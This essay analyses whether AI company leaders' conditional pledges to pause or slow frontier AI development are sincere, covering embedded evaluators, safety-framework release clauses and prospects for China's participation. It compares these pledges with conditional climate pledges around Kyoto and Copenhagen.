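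A week later, on 6 December, Amodei described on social media the condition on which he would back a full pause. Betz (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would support a freeze only if it was verifiable, global and included China. 杨 (2026) reported the same position for the Chinese site DoNews in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, a headline that means "unless the whole world pauses AI development together, we won't stop either". Both headlines are fair, because someone who would pause only if everybody pauses won't pause now.

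According to 杨, Amodei said that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable agreement. He thought such an agreement was very unlikely but worth attempting, and that a worldwide slowdown was more realistic.

This is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with "undesirable" six days earlier. A verified global pause would address the fear that authoritarian states will get there first, but not his other two reasons, the benefits forgone and his belief that safe development is possible. So "would support" could mean that he regards a global pause as good in itself, as a sincere signer would, or that he would accept one if others insisted.

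Amodei wants the government to have the power to halt AI development, but he opposes a pause by the United States alone. These positions are in tension because a president could use that power only on American companies. Amodei might answer that a government should have the power for emergencies without using it now, and that it would need the power to carry out its side of a treaty.

The table compares the main promises and proposals. The last column shows who would decide whether the condition had been met, if the speaker indicated this.

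| Statement | What must happen first | What follows | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A value-aligned, safety-conscious rival nears AGI | OpenAI stops competing and assists it | OpenAI |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | All the other big AI companies are willing to pause | He would advocate a pause | Not stated |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Major companies in several countries, notably the US and China, agree | They all stop at the same time | Rules that everyone can verify |
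| Amodei, September 2026 | Developers in democratic countries coordinate, with government help | They limit the rate of unchecked progress | Embedded evaluators confirm compliance |
| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Anthropic concludes that nobody can build AI safely | "We would stop" | Anthropic |
| Amodei, 6 December 2026 | A verifiable global agreement that includes China | He would support a pause | Not stated |

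### What the companies do without waiting

A company can pause without its rivals' agreement. Altman said OpenAI had to pause its own model training after the Hugging Face break-in. It paused because of an accident rather than to keep a pledge, at a time when no agreement had yet led to a pause, and its competitors were free to continue.

Anthropic's unconditional measures are more deliberate. Amodei wrote that by November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators and the White House had advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Huamani and Chan write that the arrangement gives evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. In Amodei's outline, they check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods are safe. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.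 The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' authority, since a bank supervisor can draw on a regulator's legal powers and his outline doesn't give evaluators the authority to halt a training run.

Admitting embedded evaluators requires little of the companies, but it still matters to the conditional promises. Every demanding version of the condition includes verification, and rivals can't verify a pause unless someone can look inside the companies. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment about pace verifiable. By admitting them now, Anthropic and OpenAI would remove one excuse for saying later that a joint slowdown was impossible to check. The excuse that matters most to Amodei would remain, because evaluators inside American companies can't see what Chinese laboratories are training.

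According to 杨, Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and its alignment work. It transferred more than 100 people from core research and development to safety, alignment and monitoring, and fixed over 18,000 security vulnerabilities in its internal systems. AIAIAI.FYI described the delay as a postponed release, but a company that only postpones a release can still use the finished model to build the next one. Starting the training later delays that internal use as well as the release.

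The difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it will do only with others is clearest in self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, the company waits 14 days before using it for research to make the next generation more capable. 杨 describes the wait as a trial. Amodei proposes a law requiring a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer.

Under the 14-day rule, a developer that trains three new frontier models a year would go 42 days a year without using its newest model for this research. Under the proposed law, it would go between 180 and 270 days. It could keep using its previous model throughout, so research would slow down but not stop.

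Anthropic waits 14 days without asking for anything in return, but will wait a further 46 to 76 days only if a law binds its competitors too. That condition is reasonable, because a short wait alone gives rivals a small advantage, while a long one could let them pull ahead by a whole generation of models. But Anthropic gives something up now by waiting 14 days, and gives up nothing more unless Congress acts. An observer judging the company's willingness to hold back should therefore give it credit for the 14 days now, and wait before giving it credit for the rest.

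The law's condition is also easier to meet than the one for a pause, because Congress could pass the law without Beijing's agreement. Once it applied, no developer would have to rely on another's promise. The offer of 60 to 90 days is therefore more serious than the promise to support a global freeze, even though it would restrain the company far less.

### Promises that lapse if rivals don't join

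In their published safety policies, developers have often reversed the condition. The company starts out bound by a safeguard, and a release clause frees it if its rivals behave worse. When nobody is sure what the rivals are doing, a company that has promised to stop once others stop keeps going, whereas a company with a release clause has to keep its safeguard until it can establish that a rival has dropped its own.

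Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI could lower its own requirements if another developer released a model with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

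The last requirement matters most, because it stops two companies with this clause from taking turns lowering their safeguards. Suppose one of them lets its protection slip. The stricter company may then lower its own safeguards, but must keep them better than the other's. The laxer company can't use the clause in turn, because its rival still has the better safeguards. One careless company can still lower the standard for a careful one, however. OpenAI itself decides whether each requirement has been met, which is the same weakness as in the Charter.

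Google DeepMind's release clause was looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer adopts them. Securing one dangerous model achieves little when an equally dangerous one is easy to steal elsewhere. It therefore presented those safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them "may depend" on whether others adopted similar ones. The reasoning is sound for some safeguards, especially protection against theft. But the clause sets no threshold for how many rivals must fall short, or by how much, and it doesn't oblige Google DeepMind to stay ahead of them.

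Anthropic moved further than either, because it began with the strictest promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. This commitment applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe.

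A note in the October 2024 version widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic argued that it would then be adding only a little to the existing danger. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

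In February 2026, the third version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the commitment to pause even if others did not. *Time* magazine reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told the magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

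A second condition can make a company much less likely to have to pause. Say a company sees a 30 percent chance that one of its models will become seriously dangerous, and a 20 percent chance that it would be clearly in the lead if that happened. Under the 2023 promise, the chance that it would have to pause is 30 percent. With both conditions, the chance is 6 percent. The new condition makes some sense, because a leader has time to wait and a pause by a company in third place may change very little. But it also means the company wouldn't have to pause in a close race, the situation its leaders say they are most worried about.

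## Do the signers expect their conditions to fail?

Amodei has answered for himself. When he said he would support a verified global pause, he also called one very unlikely. Hassabis didn't sound much more hopeful at Davos. But a signer who expects a condition to fail may still badly want it to succeed, and nobody can read a signer's mind to find out. The public can only watch what signers do. Four questions help:

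- Does the signer spend money and influence on bringing the condition about?
- Does it accept partial versions? A company that wants every lab to stop should usually be pleased if three of them slow down.
- Does it take the steps it could take alone? Some precautions are affordable even if no rival copies them.
- Does it move the condition when it comes closer? If a company asks for its American rivals to agree, gets that, and then asks for China as well, it has given people a good reason to doubt it.

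A good answer to one of these questions is only modest evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company may also let outside evaluators into its offices when it is under public scrutiny.

### What the companies have done without waiting

Late on 12 September, hours after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks is an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Axios). The dare was hostile but a fair test, and the companies have now had about 12 weeks to respond.

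Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic took 33 days to start. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive that access, and that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also evaluating Anthropic. OpenAI took 65 days. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

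The arrangements differ a good deal. The details in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and a detailed review by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

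| Company and evaluator | Scale | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six staff with workspace, company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six staff for four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| OpenAI, Transluce | On site for six weeks | Covers OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
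| OpenAI, METR | Two planned assessments | The first covers a single large training run |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's version is narrower than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz seems right both to be glad that OpenAI did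 this much when nobody was forcing it to and to conclude that it hadn't met Altman's commitment.

Anthropic's version also has a weakness, because a rival trying to decide whether Anthropic had really slowed down would need the kind of information that Anthropic wants to keep from rivals. In November METR published a redacted report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, and on 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material because it could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, but the letter accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

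Anthropic gave up more when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That description is fair, because six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

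Anthropic is moving more slowly than it could, but a good deal faster than it used to. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. At that speed, the 46 weeks left in a year after a six-week delay would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. Subtracting another six weeks for three 14-day waits would reduce the 92 to 80. Even 80 is too low, because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and the waits.

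Altman told *Fortune* in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in November. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already criticized Amodei for those plans, writing that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". I would not put much weight on either decision, because postponing a share sale doesn't slow any model down, and a company can have several reasons to postpone one. But a listing does bring in thousands of shareholders who stand to lose money in a pause, which makes a promise to pause harder to keep.

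Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's essay on the same day as Altman. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct and the details needed working through, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither man committed himself to a step that an outsider could check. According to Berkowitz, Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. He did sign the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but he incorporated xAI (now SpaceXAI) that same month. Someone who sincerely wanted a pause but didn't expect one might also have started a company as a fallback. Even so, of the four leaders, Musk has the widest gap between what he has asked of the industry and what he has done himself.

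### Working for the condition

The most direct way for a lab to make a joint slowdown more likely is to ask a government to impose one, as the AI safety advocate Mikhail Samin argued during the 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. He thought it extremely unlikely that all the other big companies would agree to stop unless the US government told them to, so a promise from Hassabis would be useful as a statement of his views but not as a commitment. Samin suggested that the strikers instead demand that the company ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. A defender of the strike replied that the strikers' original demand was clever because Google DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, and campaigners would get the publicity.

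The labs' conduct has improved by Samin's standard. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, describes leaders of all four companies calling for limits on the same day. Anthropic takes a real risk by asking for a government power to halt development, because it can't control what Congress does with the idea. The company may also hope to influence the drafting, and Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture.

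Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, and chatbot subscribers have already sued over the September statements. Amodei's request for government help with coordination is compatible with Altman's remark that safety work needn't wait for an exemption. A company can test its own model for an extra month without asking anyone, but agreeing with a rival that both will do so is legally risky. A sincere signer would ask for legal relief, but so would one that wanted an excuse for delay, so the request alone is weak evidence of sincerity. Altman's remark is more useful because critics can hold OpenAI to it.

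Political donations are harder to fake than speeches. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's donation made binding American rules a little more likely and Brockman's a little less, but neither donation brought Beijing closer to an agreement. Both are poor evidence of what either company wants now, because they came before the September proposals and Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's.

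Signers can also invest in ways of checking a deal. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing data in November on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign. Companies that want to limit how fast models improve need some way to measure improvement, and the figures give rivals useful information about OpenAI's progress. A worldwide pause would need much more, including some way of knowing what Chinese data centres are doing.

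### What happens when a promise falls due

Nobody has yet met the condition for a global pause, so nobody has seen whether the pause's supporters would then change the condition. Smaller cases offer mixed evidence.

Hassabis has made his condition easier to meet. In January he thought a pause was no use unless the whole world agreed on minimum standards. By July he was proposing an American standards body and a slowdown coordinated among the leading labs. An insincere signer has no reason to replace a condition that was almost certain to fail with one that might be met.

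On evaluators, by contrast, OpenAI fell back on a weaker promise. During the autumn, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A sincere signer should accept a partial deal like this, and Anthropic signed it too. But the Accord asked for less than Altman had promised on 12 September. Once his promise fell due, OpenAI presented its four assessors as fulfilling the Accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention what Altman had promised. OpenAI may still keep that promise, because it calls the programme a first phase.

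Anthropic kept its September promise on evaluators within weeks. Seven months before making that promise, however, it had dropped an older commitment to pause alone if its safety work fell behind, even though its models were far closer to the dangers in question than they had been in 2023. It blamed racing by its rivals, but they had also been racing in 2023, though less quickly. Any future promise to pause will probably come under the same pressure.

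### Would China agree?

Most American commentary assumes that China would not join a voluntary slowdown. Berkowitz wrote on 13 September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of alarm. Two days later Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, described China's refusal as a general expectation. Both are American journalists who were writing in the first days after Amodei's essay. Their judgements are much better evidence of what American executives were likely to believe when they made their pledges than of what Beijing would do if Washington made a serious offer.

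China's record on AI diplomacy is mixed. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. A year later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. These steps show that China is willing to talk and sign agreements, but they are little evidence that it would slow down, because none of them required a Chinese company to train a smaller model or delay its work.

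In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as part of a Chinese state visit. Amodei applauded them in a footnote to his second essay. A hotline doesn't restrain anyone, but it could be useful if an AI agent released in one country started attacking computers in the other and officials had to find out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. It's also a small step towards the kind of contact a larger deal would need. Such steps can take years to lead to a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972.

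How likely China is to agree depends on the proposal. Beijing would give up very little by joining a shared ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A verified halt to all frontier training would require it to let foreigners inspect its data centres and accept, at least for a time, that American models were better. Amodei's "very unlikely" seems a reasonable estimate for the halt but would be much too pessimistic for the ban. A signer who says "only if China joins" and means the halt has therefore chosen about the hardest condition available.

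Amodei's position on chips adds to the problem because it may make an agreement with China less likely. He wants the United States to seek an agreement "while also holding the line on export controls", the rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports for restraining China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

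There is a good case that it does. Chinese leaders could see the slowdown as a way to hold them in second place while the controls stop them from catching up by other means. They might also suspect that Washington would use any pause to prepare its next advance. The difficulty of buying American chips also gives Chinese companies more reason to make their own, which in time leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

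The case on the other side is also good. A country that is well behind, and can't buy the chips to catch up, has less to lose by stopping. American negotiators could offer to relax export controls in return for inspections. Some controls would also help with verification. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location, which inspectors checking on a pause would also want to know.

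Much depends on whether the controls are really meant to be traded away. "Holding the line" doesn't sound like an offer to relax them. At Davos, Amodei wanted to cut off chip sales to make China's agreement unnecessary, not easier to get. If the controls are permanent, they mainly help American companies slow down among themselves, and they probably make a global deal harder. None of this proves that Amodei wants talks with China to fail. He was arguing for tighter controls in January 2025, long before he proposed pacing. But he could make his support for a global pause more convincing by saying what China would get in return for joining one.

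### Hollow promises and power grabs

Sinofsky's remark that the companies "could just stop" is literally true. Amodei replies in his September essay that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them, which he thinks would be a serious danger to national security.

Suppose, for illustration, that American labs are six months ahead and that both sides would normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop completely, they lose their lead in six months. At half speed they lose it in 12 months, and at three-quarters speed in 24. So the reply is strong against a long halt by American labs alone and much weaker against a moderate slowdown. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as accepting this, and agrees with him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The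 reply also applies to American labs as a group, so it gives no reason for one of them to refuse to slow down when its American rivals are willing to.

Karpf makes a subtler accusation than Sinofsky. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, which he says he can't believe of Altman's or Musk's, but he thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic will revise them if they hinder it. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators, who lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have. He argues that if the company pays them far less than its own engineers, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if it pays them the same, they will depend on it. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with its client Enron.

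The worry about independence is widespread. Olson reports that industry sceptics point to many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and that these ties make METR unacceptable to competitors. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's November report is some evidence against the Enron comparison, since it included a finding that was awkward for a company calling for a slower pace. NPR notes that the report led to calls for new regulation. Karpf is right, though, that METR has no power to make Anthropic act on what it finds.

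Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue instead that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve those labs' lead. This complaint is often mentioned alongside the charge that the pledges are insincere, but the two conflict. If a slowdown would protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's position, they have a selfish reason to want one, and a company that wants its condition to be met is not making an insincere pledge, whatever its motives. The gazelle and frog examples from signalling theory don't help here because they concern whether a signal is honest, while this complaint is about who gains from the deal.

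A critic can combine the two accusations only by applying them to different deals. Perhaps the labs want American rules that would burden smaller competitors, and talk about a global pause because they know it won't happen. That would fit much of what they have done, but so would the simpler explanation that they are worried about the risks, prefer solutions that suit them, and have concentrated on the deals they think they can get.

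Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has made the fullest case for the companies' good faith. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) points out that people with no AI products to sell also fear AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he also hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that might eventually work with an international body.

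The 2017 evidence is the most relevant to conditional pledges because it shows Amodei trying to bring about something like the condition years before he had a company whose reputation could benefit. The story is less flattering to OpenAI, since Hedley says Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

Alexander argues persuasively that the warnings aren't a marketing trick, but someone can sincerely fear AI and still make an insincere promise about it. Amodei's fears in 2013 don't show what he would do in 2027 if Beijing agreed and his shareholders objected. The history also covers individuals better than companies, and a company would need the support of its board and investors to honour a pledge.

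### Signing what you expect to fail

The 2023 pause letter is a test case for whether people can honestly sign a call for something they don't expect to happen. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of its early signers for *Why They're Worried*. Most were among the first hundred with public addresses or had ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Struckman and Kupiec were students. The pair received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several didn't think one was realistic or even the right step. One of them, the technology executive Alessandro Perilli, doubted that any signer had expected a pause. Another, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line of the letter.

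They signed anyway because the letter might achieve other things they wanted. Some hoped to alert regulators or the public. Others wanted to give developers an excuse to be careful, and Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it did give companies some cover. All of them agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and they could want the letter to succeed even if they thought it unlikely to.

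The sample is small, and people who were embarrassed about signing may have been less likely to reply. More importantly, most of these signatories, unlike the heads of AI companies, were asking someone else to stop. A retired professor who signed the letter had no training run to cancel and gained little from appearing responsible. When Hassabis or Amodei supports a pause, he is talking about his own company, which gets the credit for appearing responsible.

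The interviews still suggest asking the executives what their statements are meant to achieve if the pause never comes. The professors could say what they hoped for in that case: attention, regulation, and cover for cautious developers. An executive who supports a global pause but expects it to fail should be able to answer too, and people can then check whether the company is helping to achieve that aim.

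## Were conditional climate pledges ever triggered?

Since the 1990s, some governments have promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions further if other countries did too. Others, mostly poorer, have promised to cut further if richer countries paid. Around the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, the EU, Australia, Japan, Norway and New Zealand all offered larger cuts on condition that others acted, and none of them adopted the larger cut. Offers that depended on money did slightly better, because some of the money arrived.

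### The Senate's condition

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree a climate treaty, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The senators declared that the United States should not sign a treaty limiting rich countries' emissions unless it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries over the same period. They also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

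Strictly speaking, this was a refusal and not a pledge, because a senator who says "not unless China joins" hasn't promised to say yes if China does. The condition also had almost no chance of being met at Kyoto, because governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that this round of talks would add no new commitments for developing countries. An opinion article printed in the Congressional Record (1997) on the day of the vote predicted that the treaty would fail the Senate's criteria. The prediction was based on the Clinton administration's recent decision not to publish a formal estimate of the economic effects.

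At Kyoto the United States accepted a target of 7 percent below its 1990 emissions, according to the Congressional Record (1998), while developing countries accepted none. Bill Clinton's administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

An observer can infer very little from a unanimous vote about which voters were sincere. John Kerry voted for the resolution, and 18 years later, as secretary of state, he helped negotiate the Paris Agreement, under which every country submits a climate plan. Other senators who voted for it opposed any limits on emissions.

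The Paris Agreement also came closest to meeting the Senate's condition. It doesn't set binding emissions targets for rich countries while exempting poor ones, so it seems to pass the Senate's first test. Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel*, notes that the resolution's terms weren't limited to Kyoto and finds it curious that the resolution is absent from evaluations of Paris. Opponents of climate treaties were still citing it before Paris. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that any later agreement violating the resolution should suffer Kyoto's fate.

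The Paris Agreement removed the exemption for developing countries, which should have softened opposition if the exemption had been the real objection. But Donald Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave the agreement, and he still complained that it was too easy on China and India. Most of the senators of 1997 had left office by then, so this is poor evidence about any one of them. Still, anyone who had spent those 20 years trying to meet the Senate's condition would have gained little.

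### The Copenhagen offers

The Copenhagen summit produced a political agreement, the Copenhagen Accord, instead of a binding treaty. Rich countries submitted emissions targets for 2020, and several submitted a range whose upper end depended on what other countries did. The European Commission's staff paper *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) sets out their conditions.

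| Government | Cut promised regardless | Larger cut offered | Condition for the larger cut | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% below 1990 | 30% | Comparable cuts by other developed countries and a fair contribution from the more advanced developing ones | Kept 20% |
| Australia | 5% below 2000 | Up to 15%, or 25% | For 15%, substantial restraint by major developing countries and comparable commitments by rich ones; for 25%, a deal able to hold greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million | Kept 5% |
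| Japan | None | 25% below 1990 | A "fair and effective" framework that includes all major economies, with ambitious targets | Replaced it in 2013 with 3.8% below 2005 |
| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40% | A global agreement in which major emitters accept cuts in line with limiting warming to 2°C | Kept 30% |
| New Zealand | None | 10–20% below 1990 | A global agreement with a 2°C goal, comparable efforts by rich countries, action by emerging ones, and rules on forests and carbon trading | Chose 5% in 2013 |

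Each government decided whether its own condition had been met. No outside body could declare a condition met and the larger cut due.

The unconditional parts made a big difference. The EU, Norway and Australia had each promised a minimum cut whatever happened, and they kept that promise. Norway relied heavily on buying emissions credits abroad, since its own emissions in 2020 were only a few percent below 1990. Japan and New Zealand had promised no minimum, and both ended up with a target much weaker than anything they had offered. In 2010 the Commission's staff had written that it wasn't clear what Japan would do if it was dissatisfied with the international framework. Japan also had an unforeseen reason to weaken its target, because the Fukushima disaster of 2011 led it to shut down its nuclear reactors. But its new target allowed it to emit slightly more in 2020 than it had in 1990.

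Japan's offer had looked like the most generous of the five, although Japan had promised nothing if its condition failed. The Commission's staff estimated the carbon price (the charge per tonne of carbon dioxide) that each country would need to meet its target at home. Japan would have needed a price of €136, compared with €34 for the EU's 20 percent cut.

Russia offered to cut emissions by 15 to 25 percent from 1990 levels, depending partly on commitments by all the largest emitters. Its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry, so even the larger cut would have left them about 18 percent above their 2005 level. The Commission's staff thought this might be no lower than emissions would have been without any policy. Russia could therefore have kept its promise at almost no cost even if other countries had met its condition.

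Some offers depended on other offers. The United States promised to cut emissions to 17 percent below 2005 levels "in conformity with anticipated U.S. energy and climate legislation", which the Senate never passed. Canada promised the same percentage cut, to be aligned with whatever the United States enacted. Iceland offered a 30 percent cut as part of a joint effort with the EU, so its offer depended on the EU's condition.

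If every rich country had moved to the top of its range, their combined cut would have risen from 12 to 18 percent below 1990 levels, still short of the 25 to 40 percent that climate scientists associated with the 2°C goal. With the developing countries' higher pledges added, global emissions in 2020 would have been 48.7 billion tonnes instead of 50 billion. The staff paper's best estimate of the level needed was 44 billion, so meeting all of the conditions would have closed only about a fifth of the gap.

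By that arithmetic, the conditions of the most ambitious offers would not clearly have been met even if every country, including Norway and Australia, had done the most it offered. Norway wanted major emitters to accept cuts in line with 2°C, and Australia's offer of 25 percent required a deal capable of stabilising greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million. A world that emitted 48 billion tonnes in 2020 could in principle still have met those goals, but Joeri Rogelj and colleagues (2010), whose analysis the Commission's staff cited, calculated that it would then have had to cut emissions by 5 percent a year for a decade, which they considered problematic.

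### Why the EU never moved to 30 percent

Among the signers, the EU has the best claim to sincerity. It wrote its 20 percent cut into law before Copenhagen, when no other large developed emitter had binding legislation for the period after 2012. Its revised emissions trading law also set out a procedure for tightening the rules if a suitable international agreement was reached, which it would have had little reason to include if it hoped never to carry out its conditional pledge.

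EU leaders first offered the larger emissions cut, 30 percent, in March 2007 and confirmed the offer in December 2008. They would make the cut if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed in line with their "responsibilities and capabilities". In a document published in May 2010, the European Commission concluded that these conditions "are clearly not met".

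The main problem was the United States, and whether its offer met the condition depends on how one compares it with the EU's. The figures below are from the staff paper.

| Measure | US offer | EU's 20% cut | EU's 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in emissions from 1990 | −3% | −20% | −30% |
| Change in emissions from 2005 | −17% | −13% | −24% |
| Carbon price needed without international trading | €32–33 | €34 | €69 |

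The American offer was comparable to the cut the EU was already going to make, but not to the larger cut the EU was offering. Measured by carbon price, moving to 30 percent would have required about twice the effort the United States had promised. The Commission's staff also argued that the United States should have offered more than the EU because it was richer, had done less and had more emissions left to cut. The Commission's verdict was reasonable on the evidence about America alone.

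The economist Frank Jotzo compared the same offers in other ways and found them much closer together. In *Comparing the Copenhagen emissions targets* (2010), he converted the targets of thirteen large emitters into four common measures, including the cut relative to what each country would have emitted without new policies. By that measure, the American target and the midpoint of the EU's range were both cuts of about 25 percent, and China's target was a cut of just over 25 percent. China had promised to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020, and he found that the targets of the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia and Canada implied reductions in almost the same range.

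Jotzo concluded that the main developing countries' targets were commensurate with what rich countries had pledged. If that is right, developing countries had arguably met their part of the EU's condition. Jotzo acknowledges that estimates of what would have happened without new policies are open to dispute, and other analysts thought China's target was close to business as usual. EU leaders had not said how they would measure "comparable", so nobody could prove them wrong if they said the condition had not been met. Disputes like this are one reason some economists would rather negotiate a common carbon price on "I will if you will" terms.

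The expected cost of the EU's 30 percent cut fell while the condition for it remained unmet. In 2008 the Commission had expected the 20 percent cut to cost at least €70 billion a year by 2020. It lowered that estimate to €48 billion after the financial crisis reduced output and therefore emissions. The full 30 percent cut would now cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than the EU had been prepared to spend on the 20 percent cut. Going from 20 to 30 percent would cost about €33 billion, or 0.2 percent of GDP. The Commission also expected this further cut to save €3 billion on pollution control and bring health benefits worth €3.5 billion to €8 billion, reducing its net cost to between €22 billion and €27 billion.

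The economic crisis made a 30 percent target cheaper, but it also left businesses and governments with less money to spend, so the move didn't become popular. When the climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, presented the analysis, she said that the answer to whether conditions were right "would be no". News reports collected in Wild Singapore News' *Climate commissioner Connie Hedegaard claims that economic crisis has made it cheaper* (2010) describe the Commission losing enthusiasm under pressure from industry and member states, while Britain's energy secretary, Chris Huhne, promised to push for 30 percent. The German think tank cep's *CO2 Reduction beyond 20% (Communication)* objected even to keeping the option open, on the grounds that acting alone would cost the EU money and do nothing for the climate.

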